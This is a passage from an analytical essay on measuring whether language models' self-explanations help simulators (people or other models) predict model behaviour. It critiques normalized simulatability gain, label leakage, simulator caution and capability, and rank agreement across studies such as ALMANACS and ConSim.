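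Mills and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because language models are good at learning from examples in a prompt. They infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to report a false one. Hong and Roth, however, found that explanations helped language models more than people. The results may differ because the simulators had different amounts of information beforehand. With ten examples of the target model's answers, GPT-4 could learn much of its behaviour without explanations. Hong and Roth's simulators had only one answer, so an explanation could add more. If so, testing with a language model may understate the benefit to people in one test and overstate it in another, and no fixed correction would work for both.

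### The case for people

The main argument for using people is that many explanations are written for them. Chen and colleagues want explanations to help users understand what a model can and can't do, so that they don't misuse it or trust it too much. Even when they used GPT-4 to make the predictions, Chen and colleagues treated human judgement as the standard for it to approximate.

A language model may also benefit from an explanation that a person could hardly use. To check that GPT-4 can use explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula that adds up five weighted scores and converts the sum into a probability. The error in GPT-4's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.54 without an explanation. A rough verbal description of the formula reduced it to 0.30, and a list of the exact weights and known scores to 0.16. This is good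 evidence that GPT-4 can apply an accurate explanation to new cases. But most people would struggle to do the same with a list of decimals, so a test with GPT-4 alone might favour explanations that don't help them.

A simulator may also share the target model's mistakes. If both models wrongly classify pigs as non-omnivores, the simulator will correctly predict the target's answer from the explanation about chopsticks, and the explanation will score well even though it misleads human readers. This is most likely when the simulator and the target are the same model, as they were when Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict GPT-4's preferences.

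Human studies can also reveal problems that a language model's accuracy doesn't. Participants in Hong and Roth's study became more confident, which is probably its most worrying result, and the study would not have found this with GPT-4.1 in their place.

The human standard also varies between studies. Chen and colleagues recruited online workers who had passed an exam, Limpijankit and colleagues used students from a language-processing lab, and most of Hong and Roth's volunteers often used language models. Results from these groups can't show how well a patient would predict a model's medical advice after reading its explanation.

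### The case for language models

The most obvious argument for using language models as simulators is that they save human work. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five simulators that each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. At one prediction a minute, people would need 21,000 hours to make these 1.26 million predictions, which is more than ten years of full-time work for one person. Mills and colleagues add that developers can't automatically tune an explanation method if every adjustment requires a new study with people.

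Language models also make it easier to apply the same instructions to every item and to rerun a test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, three simulators from different developers (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4) agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Results therefore depend less on which of the three is used, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them. Language models may agree because they have similar knowledge of the task, and they can agree without using the explanation.

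Sometimes the intended reader of an explanation is a language model. Mayne and colleagues point out that some AI safety methods depend on oversight of a model's written reasoning. If another language model provides that oversight, the test should use that model or a similar one as the simulator, and human predictions would be less relevant.

Studies from later in 2026 have mainly used language models as simulators, but have not settled how well they represent people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a follow-up by Hong and Roth, uses GPT-5 mini as the simulator and checks some of the results with DeepSeek-R1. It justifies this choice by citing research that language models can approximate human judgements in other settings, but calls the match between their predictions and human thinking an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains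 a model with the same architecture as the target to predict the target's answers from explanations, and uses its success to approximate how useful the explanations are to people.

Existing comparisons don't provide enough support for assuming that language-model simulators can stand in for people. A trained simulator can learn patterns from many explanations, while a person may read only one. Even two automated methods can give different results about which explanations help. Hong and Roth's follow-up also trained simulators, and for explanations that list influential parts of the text, the trained simulators' gains correlated weakly or negatively with GPT-5 mini's.

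A practical compromise would be to run the full test with language models and have people repeat a random sample of it under the same rules. Both would answer each sampled question with and without the explanation, and the comparison should cover their gains from the explanation as well as their individual predictions. The sample would need to be much larger than Hong and Roth's to detect a gain of a few points.

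Researchers who use language models as simulators must also choose which models to use, because explanations don't affect all models' predictions in the same way. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from specially trained target models improved the predictions of weaker simulators but worsened those of stronger ones.

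## How the simulator's ability changes the measured gain

A more capable simulator may gain less from an explanation because it needs less help, or gain more because it can use the explanation better. For example, a simulator that already knows that few people in Morocco eat pork has less to learn from GPT-4's explanation about the BLT. But a simulator needs a fair idea of how long turtles and sharks live to extend the comparison of monkey and human lifespans to those animals.

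*Would this change your answer?* describes both effects. Its simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and they read long transcripts along with explanations that often didn't address the exact change in question. A weak simulator may fail to use such an explanation even if it is largely correct. The strongest simulators already predict well from the transcript alone, so only a very good explanation improves their predictions.

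*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also contains a hint of the second effect. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three simulators, but the pattern reversed with a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. That simulator also matched the target model's answers less often overall, so the researchers suspect it was less capable. All four were small models (at most 15 billion parameters) that answered without written reasoning, so the comparison covers only the lower end of simulator ability.

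### Ability or caution

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about twice as much from explanations as the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Its average gain was 30.2 points from chain-of-thought explanations and 31.5 from post-hoc ones, compared with 14.9 and 15.6 for GPT-4.1. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help stronger simulators less because they already predict reasonably well without them.

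But because the scoring counted declined questions as errors, the gain has two parts, one from attempting more questions and one from answering more accurately:

gain = (change in guess rate × average selective accuracy) + (change in selective accuracy × average guess rate)

The averages are taken over the conditions with and without the explanation. For GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and the questions GPT-4 wrote, the parts are as follows:

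| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess rate, without → with explanation | 56.6% → 91.4% | 76.8% → 91.9% |
| Selective accuracy, without → with explanation | 84.3% → 88.2% | 86.0% → 88.1% |
| Gain from attempting more questions | 30 points | 13 points |
| Gain from answering more accurately | 3 points | 2 points |

The weaker simulator's 18-point lead comes almost entirely from attempting more questions. The two simulators were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, so GPT-3.5 Turbo looks more cautious than GPT-4.1 but not much less able.

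The true difference depends on how well the simulators would have done on the questions they declined. If they had answered those questions by coin toss, the gains would be the 16 and 7 points calculated earlier. If they had been as accurate on them as on the questions they attempted, the gains would be 4 and 2 points. The weaker simulator gains about twice as much under either assumption, but the sizes of both gains are very uncertain.

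Caution also explains an odd baseline. On the contextualized questions, which add facts to the original, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted only 40.5% of answers correctly without explanations, averaged over target models and explanation types. That is worse than chance, while GPT-4.1 reached 62.7%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted only 64% of these questions and GPT-4.1 about 95%, and their accuracy on attempted questions was similar, at 63% and 66%. (Both did worse than chance on Llama 3.3's answers. Without that target model, both were right on about 79% of the questions they attempted.)

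GPT-4.1 was already attempting nearly every question in this set, so it could hardly gain by attempting more. This explains its gain of less than two points better than Hong and Roth's suggestion that its high baseline left very limited room for improvement. The baseline was 62.7%, which left room to gain about 37 points.

### Five simulators that had to answer

Mayne and colleagues required a prediction for every input, so caution can't affect their results in this way. The accuracies and gains below come from their paper, but the NSG values were calculated separately by applying their formula to those accuracies.

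| Simulator | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The three open-weight simulators gained more than twice as many points as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The largest gain is 2.5 times the smallest, and normalization (NSG) reduces that ratio to 1.5.

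Explanations also narrowed the gap between the most and least accurate simulators from 14 points to 7. Gemini 3 Flash predicted about as well without explanations as Gemma 3 27B did with them.

The simulators' figures don't all come from the same data, though. Those for each open-weight simulator are based on about 122,000 pairs of predictions, and those for the other two on about 20,000. A breakdown of the data by target model suggests that the smaller set covers only the three GPT-5 models, whose explanations scored better than average. The real difference between simulators may therefore be larger than the table shows.

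In the paper's main results, averaged over all 18 target models and all five simulators, explanations raised accuracy from 70.7% to 79.1%, a gain of about 8.3 points. The open-weight simulators gained about 11.4 points on average, so the other two must have averaged only about 4. By the same calculation, their NSG is about 16%, half that of the open-weight simulators. This estimate is rough because it is sensitive to small errors in the averages, but it suggests that normalization removes less of the difference than the table implies.

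The sign of the gain varies much less than its size. The gain was positive in 89 of the 90 combinations of simulator and target model. The exception was GPT-5 mini predicting the answers of Qwen3-0.6B.

### Where the weaker simulators gain

Part of the weaker simulators' larger gain comes from correcting one particular mistake. Without explanations, all five simulators too often predicted that the target model would change its answer. Mayne and colleagues measured how often this happened when the answer had in fact stayed the same:

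| Simulator | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The weaker simulators made this mistake more often, so they had more to gain from correcting it. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell by 18.4 points, which would account for its whole gain of 11.9 points if the target models kept their answers on about two-thirds of the pairs. In that case, accuracy on changed answers would have stayed the same, and the explanations would have helped Qwen3-32B only by leading it to predict fewer changes. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't include the share of unchanged answers.

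Mayne and colleagues count correcting this bias as a benefit of explanations. They argue that accuracy with the explanation is therefore a closer estimate of faithfulness than the raw gain. But that accuracy also includes everything the simulator could have predicted without the explanation, which the baseline was meant to remove.

### Why normalization isn't enough

NSG adjusts for the number of errors a simulator can still correct, but explanations can also turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Let b be the baseline accuracy, c the share of wrong predictions that the simulator corrects after reading the explanation, and s the share of correct predictions that it spoils. Then

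gain = (1 − b) × c − b × s

NSG = c − s × b ÷ (1 − b)

If explanations never turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, NSG would equal c at any baseline accuracy. Otherwise, NSG falls as the baseline rises, because there are more correct predictions to spoil and fewer errors to correct.

Suppose every simulator corrects 44% of its errors and spoils 5.4% of its correct predictions. At a baseline of 65.0%, the gain is 11.9 points and NSG is 34%, which matches the results for Qwen3-32B. At a baseline of 79.4%, the gain is 4.8 points and NSG is 23%, which matches the results for Gemini 3 Flash. The results are therefore consistent with both simulators using explanations equally well. They are also consistent with the stronger simulator correcting a larger share of its errors and spoiling a larger share of its correct predictions, or doing less of both. Reporting c and s separately would distinguish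 these cases, and would only require comparing each simulator's predictions for the same input with and without the explanation.

At those rates, explanations would start to do more harm than good at a baseline of about 89%. A better simulator might avoid this by recognizing when an explanation is misleading, but a high baseline doesn't guarantee that skill. *Would this change your answer?* gave three strong simulators descriptions of a target model's internal activity, produced by the tool discussed earlier. It scored them by how reliably they rated prompt edits that changed the model's behaviour as more likely to do so than edits that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the descriptions, all three scored between 0.79 and 0.82. With them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.81, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

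In one case from the same work, descriptions made a simulator's prediction less accurate. A user asked Gemma 3 27B what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. From the transcript alone, the simulator put the probability that changing this default would change the behaviour at 56%. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the simulator lowered its estimate to 32%. Gemma had actually copied the default, and changing it eliminated the behaviour.

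### Choosing a simulator

The right simulator depends on what the gain is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether an explanation will help a particular reader, the simulator should resemble that reader, which is easy to arrange when the reader is a language model.

It is hard to find a language model that resembles a person, because a model with a similar baseline can still respond differently to explanations. When declined questions are scored as coin tosses, GPT-3.5 Turbo started only slightly ahead of the people in Hong and Roth's study but gained far more from explanations. Using a weak language model to represent non-experts could therefore greatly exaggerate how much explanations help them.

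The strongest available simulator seems the better choice for testing whether an explanation contains information that a reader couldn't have worked out without it. A weak simulator may gain from an explanation that merely points out something in the input that a strong one would have noticed anyway. A strong simulator may also get more out of long or badly organized explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the reasoning traces of Qwen 3 models had a lower NSG than the explanations in their answers. They suggest that length may be one reason, since the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Separate results for each simulator would show whether the stronger ones got more out of the traces.

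Mayne and colleagues write that stronger simulators gain less from explanations but "give a tighter bound". They explain this only briefly, but the claim makes sense for accuracy when the simulator has the explanation. If a simulator predicts 84% of answers correctly, an ideal reader with the same information could do at least as well, so a stronger simulator gives a higher and more informative lower bound on the ideal reader's accuracy.

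The argument doesn't apply to the gain, which is the difference between two such limits. Suppose an ideal reader would predict 85% of answers correctly without the explanation and 90% with it, a gain of 5 points. A weak simulator that improves from 65% to 77% gains 12 points, which overstates how much the explanation helps the ideal reader. A simulator that can't use the explanation gains nothing, which understates that benefit. A stronger simulator should bring both accuracies closer to the ideal reader's, but its gain could still be too high or too low.

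Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators were not state of the art. They write that more capable models might extract more from explanations or have higher baselines. Extracting more would raise the gain, while a higher baseline would lower it, so we can't simply extend the trend in their table to stronger simulators.

Using a strong simulator also requires more data. At the rates of correction and spoiling assumed above, a study would need about 100 pairs of predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting Qwen3-32B's gain, but about 450 to detect Gemini 3 Flash's. If a strong simulator leaves too little room for improvement, it is better to use harder inputs than a weaker simulator. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends new or difficult tasks for this reason, and found the clearest gains when the target model had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger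 and annoyance.

Mayne and colleagues averaged over a panel of simulators, which reduces the effect of each simulator's biases. For example, they noticed that Gemma 3 27B seemed biased towards explanations from Gemma models, while Gemini 3 Flash seemed to do relatively badly with those from Gemini models. They consider these biases marginal but would ideally have used more simulators unrelated to the target models.

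The average still depends on which simulators are on the panel. In the table of five simulators, averaging only the open-weight models would give an NSG of about 34%, while averaging only the other two would give about 24%. Mayne and colleagues aren't troubled by such shifts because they care more about whether simulators rank the target models in the same order. That is reasonable for comparing models, but their claim that the best models' explanations fix roughly a third of wrong predictions depends on the panel. They also used smaller panels for some experiments, so NSG values from different parts of their paper aren't always directly comparable.

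An average across simulators can even hide opposite effects, as it would for the specially trained explanations that helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* therefore recommends using several simulators, reporting each simulator's results separately, and favouring the more capable ones.

Separate results would also make small gains easier to interpret. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model rewrote the most influential part of the input as fluent prose, and these explanations gave the simulator, GPT-5 mini, only very small gains. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or GPT-5 mini may have been able to predict most of the answers without them. Its baseline accuracy and a weaker simulator's results on the same questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

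## Correct predictions that do not depend on the explanation

A simulator with a high baseline gets most predictions right without the explanation. It may know the correct answers, or it may follow a default such as repeating the target model's first answer. An explanation may also raise the score by revealing what a hidden label means, or by giving help that any competent explanation would give. Comparison with a no-explanation baseline accounts for correct predictions made without the explanation much better than it accounts for these gains.

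### Solving the task directly

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, met this problem when they tested explanations of text classifiers, models that sort texts into fixed classes. Their classifiers sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by verdict and tweets by emotion. The explanations consisted of *concepts*, which are patterns in a classifier's internal activity that the researchers translate into words. The test had three phases:

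1. The simulator reads a description of the task. In some conditions it also reads which concepts matter for each class.
2. It usually sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. It gets no explanations of these, because they could give the outputs away.

This test is broader than the counterfactual one because the new texts are not variants of the examples. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, Poché and colleagues detected no difference between prompts with and without concepts. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". For example, a language model can match a surgeon's biography to the option "surgeon" with little or no help from a list of concepts.

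*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a replication with the same lead author, tested for this shortcut with four newer simulators and six datasets. Its simplest prompt contained only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations. With this prompt, simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets, even though the classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts.

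A simulator that always predicts the correct label would score only 50% on a sample like this. A score of 70% means that the simulator also matched at least 40% of the errors of a classifier it had no information about.

The most likely reason is that the simulator and the classifier mislabel many of the same texts. Suppose there are two classes, and the simulator correctly labels 97% of the texts that the classifier got right but only 60% of those it got wrong, because these are harder or the dataset's own label is doubtful. On the other 40% of the classifier's errors, the simulator gives the same wrong label. Weighting the two groups equally, its score is ½ × 97% + ½ × 40% = 68.5%, so it looks as if the simulator partly understands the classifier.

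When texts are too easy to label, simulators can give the correct label instead of predicting the classifier's output. This happened with film reviews from IMDB. Without examples, all four simulators gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, including for most reviews that the classifier got wrong. On this sample, they agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

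Explanations changed few predictions. Averaged over datasets and simulators, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of texts. Concepts generally raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators, and written justifications did not reliably help any of them. The content of the concepts seemed to make little difference. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method offered "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for "dentist" and another offered only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it, but both scored 71.2%.

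The standard prompt asked for the class of a text, so the simulators may have misunderstood their task. The researchers therefore wrote a version that told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree", and changed nothing else of substance. They tested this version with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, and scores generally fell. The new instruction mentions that the classifier may disagree with the simulator but doesn't indicate where. If Qwen changed some of its answers more or less at random as a result, any score above chance would have moved towards chance.

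These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning, on datasets that were very probably in their training data. A larger simulator that reasons first might use the examples to infer where the classifier tends to go wrong. It would also be better at the classification task, so the shortcut could become weaker or stronger. The written justifications came from separate small language models, not from the classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model explains itself. The paper describes its evidence as consistent with the shortcut and does not conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations.

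Task solving raises the simulator's accuracy both with and without the explanation, which leaves less room for improvement. A study that measures the simulatability gain is therefore more likely to underrate a useful explanation than to overrate a useless one. Simulation precision has no baseline, so task solving can make a useless explanation score well.

### Explanations that decode the labels

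Poché and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by hiding the class names, so that "Surgeon" became "Class_0". A simulator that sees only the task description can then only guess. To do better, a simulator must work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. With the names hidden, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions, which seemed to show that the concepts were useful after all.

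*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this conclusion with a deliberately empty explanation, in which each concept is just the name of a class. When the class names are visible, the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon", and it scored within 0.2 points of no explanation. When the names are hidden, the simulator learns from the explanation that Class_0 means "surgeon". The explanation then scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation, although it contains nothing about how the classifier distinguishes surgeons from physicians. Once the simulator knows what the labels mean, it can solve the task as it did when the names were visible.

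The same effect probably raises the real methods' scores, because an explanation such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies a class almost as well as its name does. The best real method beat no explanation by about 11.6 points when the labels were hidden, but by at most about two points when they were visible. Most of that difference probably comes from simulators using the explanations to work out what the hidden labels stand for, although a simulator that can't recognize the classes may also rely more on whatever other information it has.

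Deleting the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since synonyms and related words reveal them too. The paper recommends including the empty explanation, or something like it, in every comparison with hidden labels. Losing to the empty explanation is a useful warning sign, but it shouldn't be enough to reject an explanation. A concept that accurately describes how the classifier separates two professions, without making clear which professions they are, could score lower than the empty explanation and still be more informative.

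This is a newer form of label leakage. Hase and colleagues studied the older form, in which the simulator reads an explanation of an answer and has to predict that same answer. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" makes it easy to pick "exhaustion" from the options. By their estimate, human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on such commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time when the task is to judge how two sentences are related. Leakage is a problem for a score that rewards it, but they don't consider it a fault in the explanation, since a good explanation usually makes clear which answer it supports.

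Their adjusted measure can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the simulator correctly predicted 92.3% of answers with one model's explanations, slightly more than the 90.1% with human-written ones. After the adjustment for leakage, the gain was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the sentence pairs, the simulator's accuracy with another model's explanations was 93.7%, but the adjusted gain was −15.8 points.

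The adjustment also has weaknesses. It gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, so if 97% leak, the other 3% determine half the score. If the gain is 5 points among the leaking explanations and −20 among the rest, the ordinary average is about 4 points, but the adjusted average is −7.5. The sorting is also imprecise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator picks the right answer from the explanation alone, and with three options it will sometimes do so by luck. When Hase and colleagues acted as the simulator, they could tell the answer from 87 of 214 explanations that the language model had sorted as non-leaking.

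This adjustment would also miss the decoding of hidden labels. It detects explanations that give away the answer on the input they explain, and *ConSim* never shows the simulator an explanation of a test text. Counterfactual tests also avoid the older form of leakage, because the explanation is for a different input. The simulator sees the target model's first answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only restates that answer gives it no new information. Chen and colleagues adopted counterfactual tests partly for this reason.

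### Default guesses

The target model's answer to the original question can help a simulator predict its answer to a new one, even without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much it helps by giving three simulators only the new question, without the original question or answer. Against this baseline, the gain was largest for Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest NSG against the usual baseline, where simulators also see the original question and answer. Qwen3-0.6B gives nearly the same answer to every question, so a single answer reveals most of its behaviour. Researchers who left the original answer out of their baseline would credit the explanation with the accuracy that comes from that answer.

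Simulators can also rely too much on the target model's first answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth measured how often their language-model simulators predicted that the target model would repeat that answer. With GPT-4's explanations, the share of these predictions fell in 26 of 28 combinations of simulator, explanation type and question set, by up to 24 percentage points. When the first answer was factually wrong, it fell in 27 of 28, by up to 30 points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations make simulators rely less on the first answer, and that this is especially helpful when that answer was wrong.

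A drop in the number of repeats is not enough to support that conclusion. Repeating the first answer is often the correct prediction, since the target models kept their first answer on 47% to 65% of the follow-up questions, depending on the set. A wrong first answer is also no reason to predict a different one, because the simulator's task is to predict the target model, which may make the same mistake again.

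The share of repeats can fall even if no prediction changes, because these simulators could decline to guess. The measure covers only "yes" and "no" predictions, so declined questions seem to drop out of it. Suppose a simulator attempts 60 of 100 questions without explanations and repeats the first answer on 45 of them, or 75%. With explanations, it makes the same 60 predictions and also attempts the other 40 questions, repeating the first answer on 20. The share of repeats is now 65%. The drop comes entirely from the 40 added predictions, so it does not show that the simulator became less likely to repeat the first answer on any given question.

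The simulators used by Mayne and colleagues had the opposite tendency to predict changes that did not occur, and explanations reduced this tendency. The difference from Hong and Roth's simulators may be due to the inputs. When two patient records differ in only one or two features, those features stand out, and a simulator may assume that they matter.

An explanation could correct this habit by naming the facts that decided the answer, so that the simulator can recognize a change in some other fact as irrelevant. It could also argue for the first answer so firmly that the simulator considers a different answer less likely. This second effect would raise the score without conveying anything about how the target model decides.

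A simple calculation shows how much the second effect could achieve. Imagine a simulator that withdraws some of its predicted changes at random and predicts the first answer instead. If it withdrew all of them, it would be copying the first answer every time, and its accuracy would equal the share of unchanged answers, u. If it withdraws only a fraction d, its accuracy moves that fraction of the way from the baseline b towards u:

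expected gain = d × (u − b)

For Qwen3-32B, false changes fell from 38.8% to 20.4%, so d is about 47%. Its baseline accuracy was 65.0% and its actual gain was 11.9 points.

| Share of unchanged answers (u) | Gain from withdrawing predicted changes at random | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 points | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 7.1 points | 11.9 points |
| 90% | 11.9 points | 11.9 points |

If the target models kept their answers on 65% of the pairs, withdrawing predictions at random would have produced no gain, so the explanations must have helped Qwen3-32B choose which predictions to withdraw. If the models kept their answers on 90%, a general reluctance to predict change could account for the entire gain. Mayne and colleagues could calculate the actual percentage from answers they already have.

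A reduced bias is evidence of an informative explanation only if the simulator doesn't also start to miss real changes at the same rate. Another check would be to tell the simulator, both with and without the explanations, how often the target model changes its answer on such pairs. If most of the gain then disappeared, the explanations had helped mainly by conveying that frequency.

### Another model's explanation

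Mayne and colleagues tested directly whether any sensible defence of an answer helps prediction as much as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table gives average NSG for up to three of the best models in each family.

| Family of the target model | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
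|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside model lacks. The advantage also appeared when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations, and ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 points of NSG depending on how much reasoning the models did.

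But the substitutes retained 88% to 95% of the NSG, and the differences in the table correspond to only about half a point to just over one point of accuracy. With effects this small, the choice of simulators matters. The main text excludes simulators related to either the target model or the model that wrote the explanation, but the formula in the appendix excludes only those related to the writer. If the formula is right, the models' own explanations and the substitutes were tested on partly different simulators, some of which were better predictors than others.

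Two models that both predict no heart disease for the same patient may well have relied on the same facts, in which case one model's explanation is also a fair description of the other. A substitute explanation can therefore do well because it is empty or because it is accurate. The average score doesn't show which, so it would be wrong to conclude that nine-tenths of the benefit is generic.

The most informative pairs are those where the two models agree on the original case but disagree on the counterfactual. In one such pair, about the saleswoman who might leave her company, the swap turned five correct predictions into wrong ones. Where the models also agree on the counterfactual, an accurate explanation of either model supports the correct prediction, so these pairs shrink the average difference. Reporting the two groups separately would show the effect of the swap much more clearly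 than the overall average does. Mayne and colleagues could also add a truly generic substitute, such as an explanation that defends the answer without mentioning any facts about the person. Its NSG would directly estimate how much reassurance alone improves predictions.

As a check, Chen and colleagues used forced explanations, in which models had to justify the answer they had rejected. This is a much easier test to pass. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which rules out that simulators simply ignored the explanations, provided the questions were equally hard in both conditions. But Chen and colleagues ran the check only on questions the model had answered correctly, so every forced explanation argued for a wrong answer. It differed from the normal explanation in the answer it supported, its truth and its connection to the model's reasoning. Any of these differences could have caused the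 drop, and so could the questions, if the generators wrote new ones for the forced explanations.

The forced explanations can't show whether the test would detect a convincing, true but irrelevant explanation of the right answer, which is the kind that should worry people most. Swapped explanations are closer to that kind, and the test could barely distinguish them from the real ones.

### Questions without a correct answer

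A simulator that sees the class names can solve the task without the explanation, but hiding the names rewards explanations for revealing them. One way to avoid both problems is to ask questions that a simulator can't answer from knowledge of the subject alone. Mills and colleagues built *ALMANACS* on this idea. They point out that if the questions were about calculus, an explanation method that produced essays on calculus would help a simulator predict any model that is usually right, even if the essays had nothing to do with the model.

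Their yes-or-no questions therefore have no objectively correct answer. They cover twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, power seeking and flattery. Each question comes from a short scenario with five blanks, and each blank has fifteen possible phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a simulator can't succeed just by interpolating between examples it has seen. The simulator never reads an explanation of the test question itself, which prevents the older form of leakage.

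The answers seem to depend on the model. Hiring decisions were the easiest topic to predict for one of the two target models and among the hardest for the other. The table shows GPT-4's average prediction error across all twelve topics, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| What GPT-4 read besides the examples | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
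| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The target model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influential words, from attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Influential words, from Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the condition without explanations. The clearest improvement was on flattery, where contrasting questions reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's own reasoning made predictions worse on average, but nearly all of the added error came from questions about a model's awareness of its own situation, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

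The results of *ALMANACS* and the low NSG on Moral Machines, the only one of Mayne and colleagues' seven datasets with no answer recorded as correct, could mean that explanations stop helping once simulators can't rely on knowing the right answer. Both results could also have other causes. The target models in *ALMANACS* were small ones from 2023 that may have explained themselves poorly, and models may be worse at explaining moral choices than medical ones.

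GPT-4 may also have had little to gain from explanations after seeing ten examples of the target model's answers. A simple statistical model fitted to the target models' answers, with no explanations, had errors of only 0.11 and 0.09. Mills and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4 can use a good explanation, but they tested this on an artificial target model whose behaviour GPT-4 predicted badly at first, with an error of 0.54. GPT-4 might not benefit from an equally good explanation when its error is already 0.10. A fairer check would test whether an accurate explanation still reduces the error for an artificial target model that GPT-4 can already predict fairly well from the examples.

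## How stable the scores and rankings are

An NSG of 30% means little by itself, because the figure changes with the inputs, the simulator and the scoring rule. It may still be useful for comparing models, since a claim that one model explains itself better than another depends only on the order of their scores. If one simulator gives two target models NSGs of 30% and 35%, and another gives them 15% and 20%, the second model scores higher with both simulators.

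### Rank agreement between simulators

Mayne and colleagues use Kendall's W to measure how far their five simulators agree on the order of the 18 target models. Each simulator ranks the models, and the sum of a model's ranks is its rank total. Then

W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of simulators, n is the number of target models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if all simulators produce the same ranking, and 0 if every model has the same rank total. Suppose two simulators rank three models and agree on the best one but rank the other two in opposite orders. The rank totals are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W is 72 ÷ 96 = 0.75.

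The five simulators also had a W of 0.75. This is a stronger result than in the example because five unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for two. For five simulators, a W of 0.75 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs.

Some of this agreement is on easy cases. Three small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B) have NSGs below 18%, and all the others are above 24%. If every simulator had put those three last in the same order and ranked the other 15 at random, W would still be about 0.54. The top nine models have NSGs between 32.8% and 36.5%, and their confidence intervals all overlap, so Gemma 3 4B's first place means very little. The trend across the six sizes of Qwen 3 is much more convincing, with NSG increasing at every step, from 11.0% to 35.6%.

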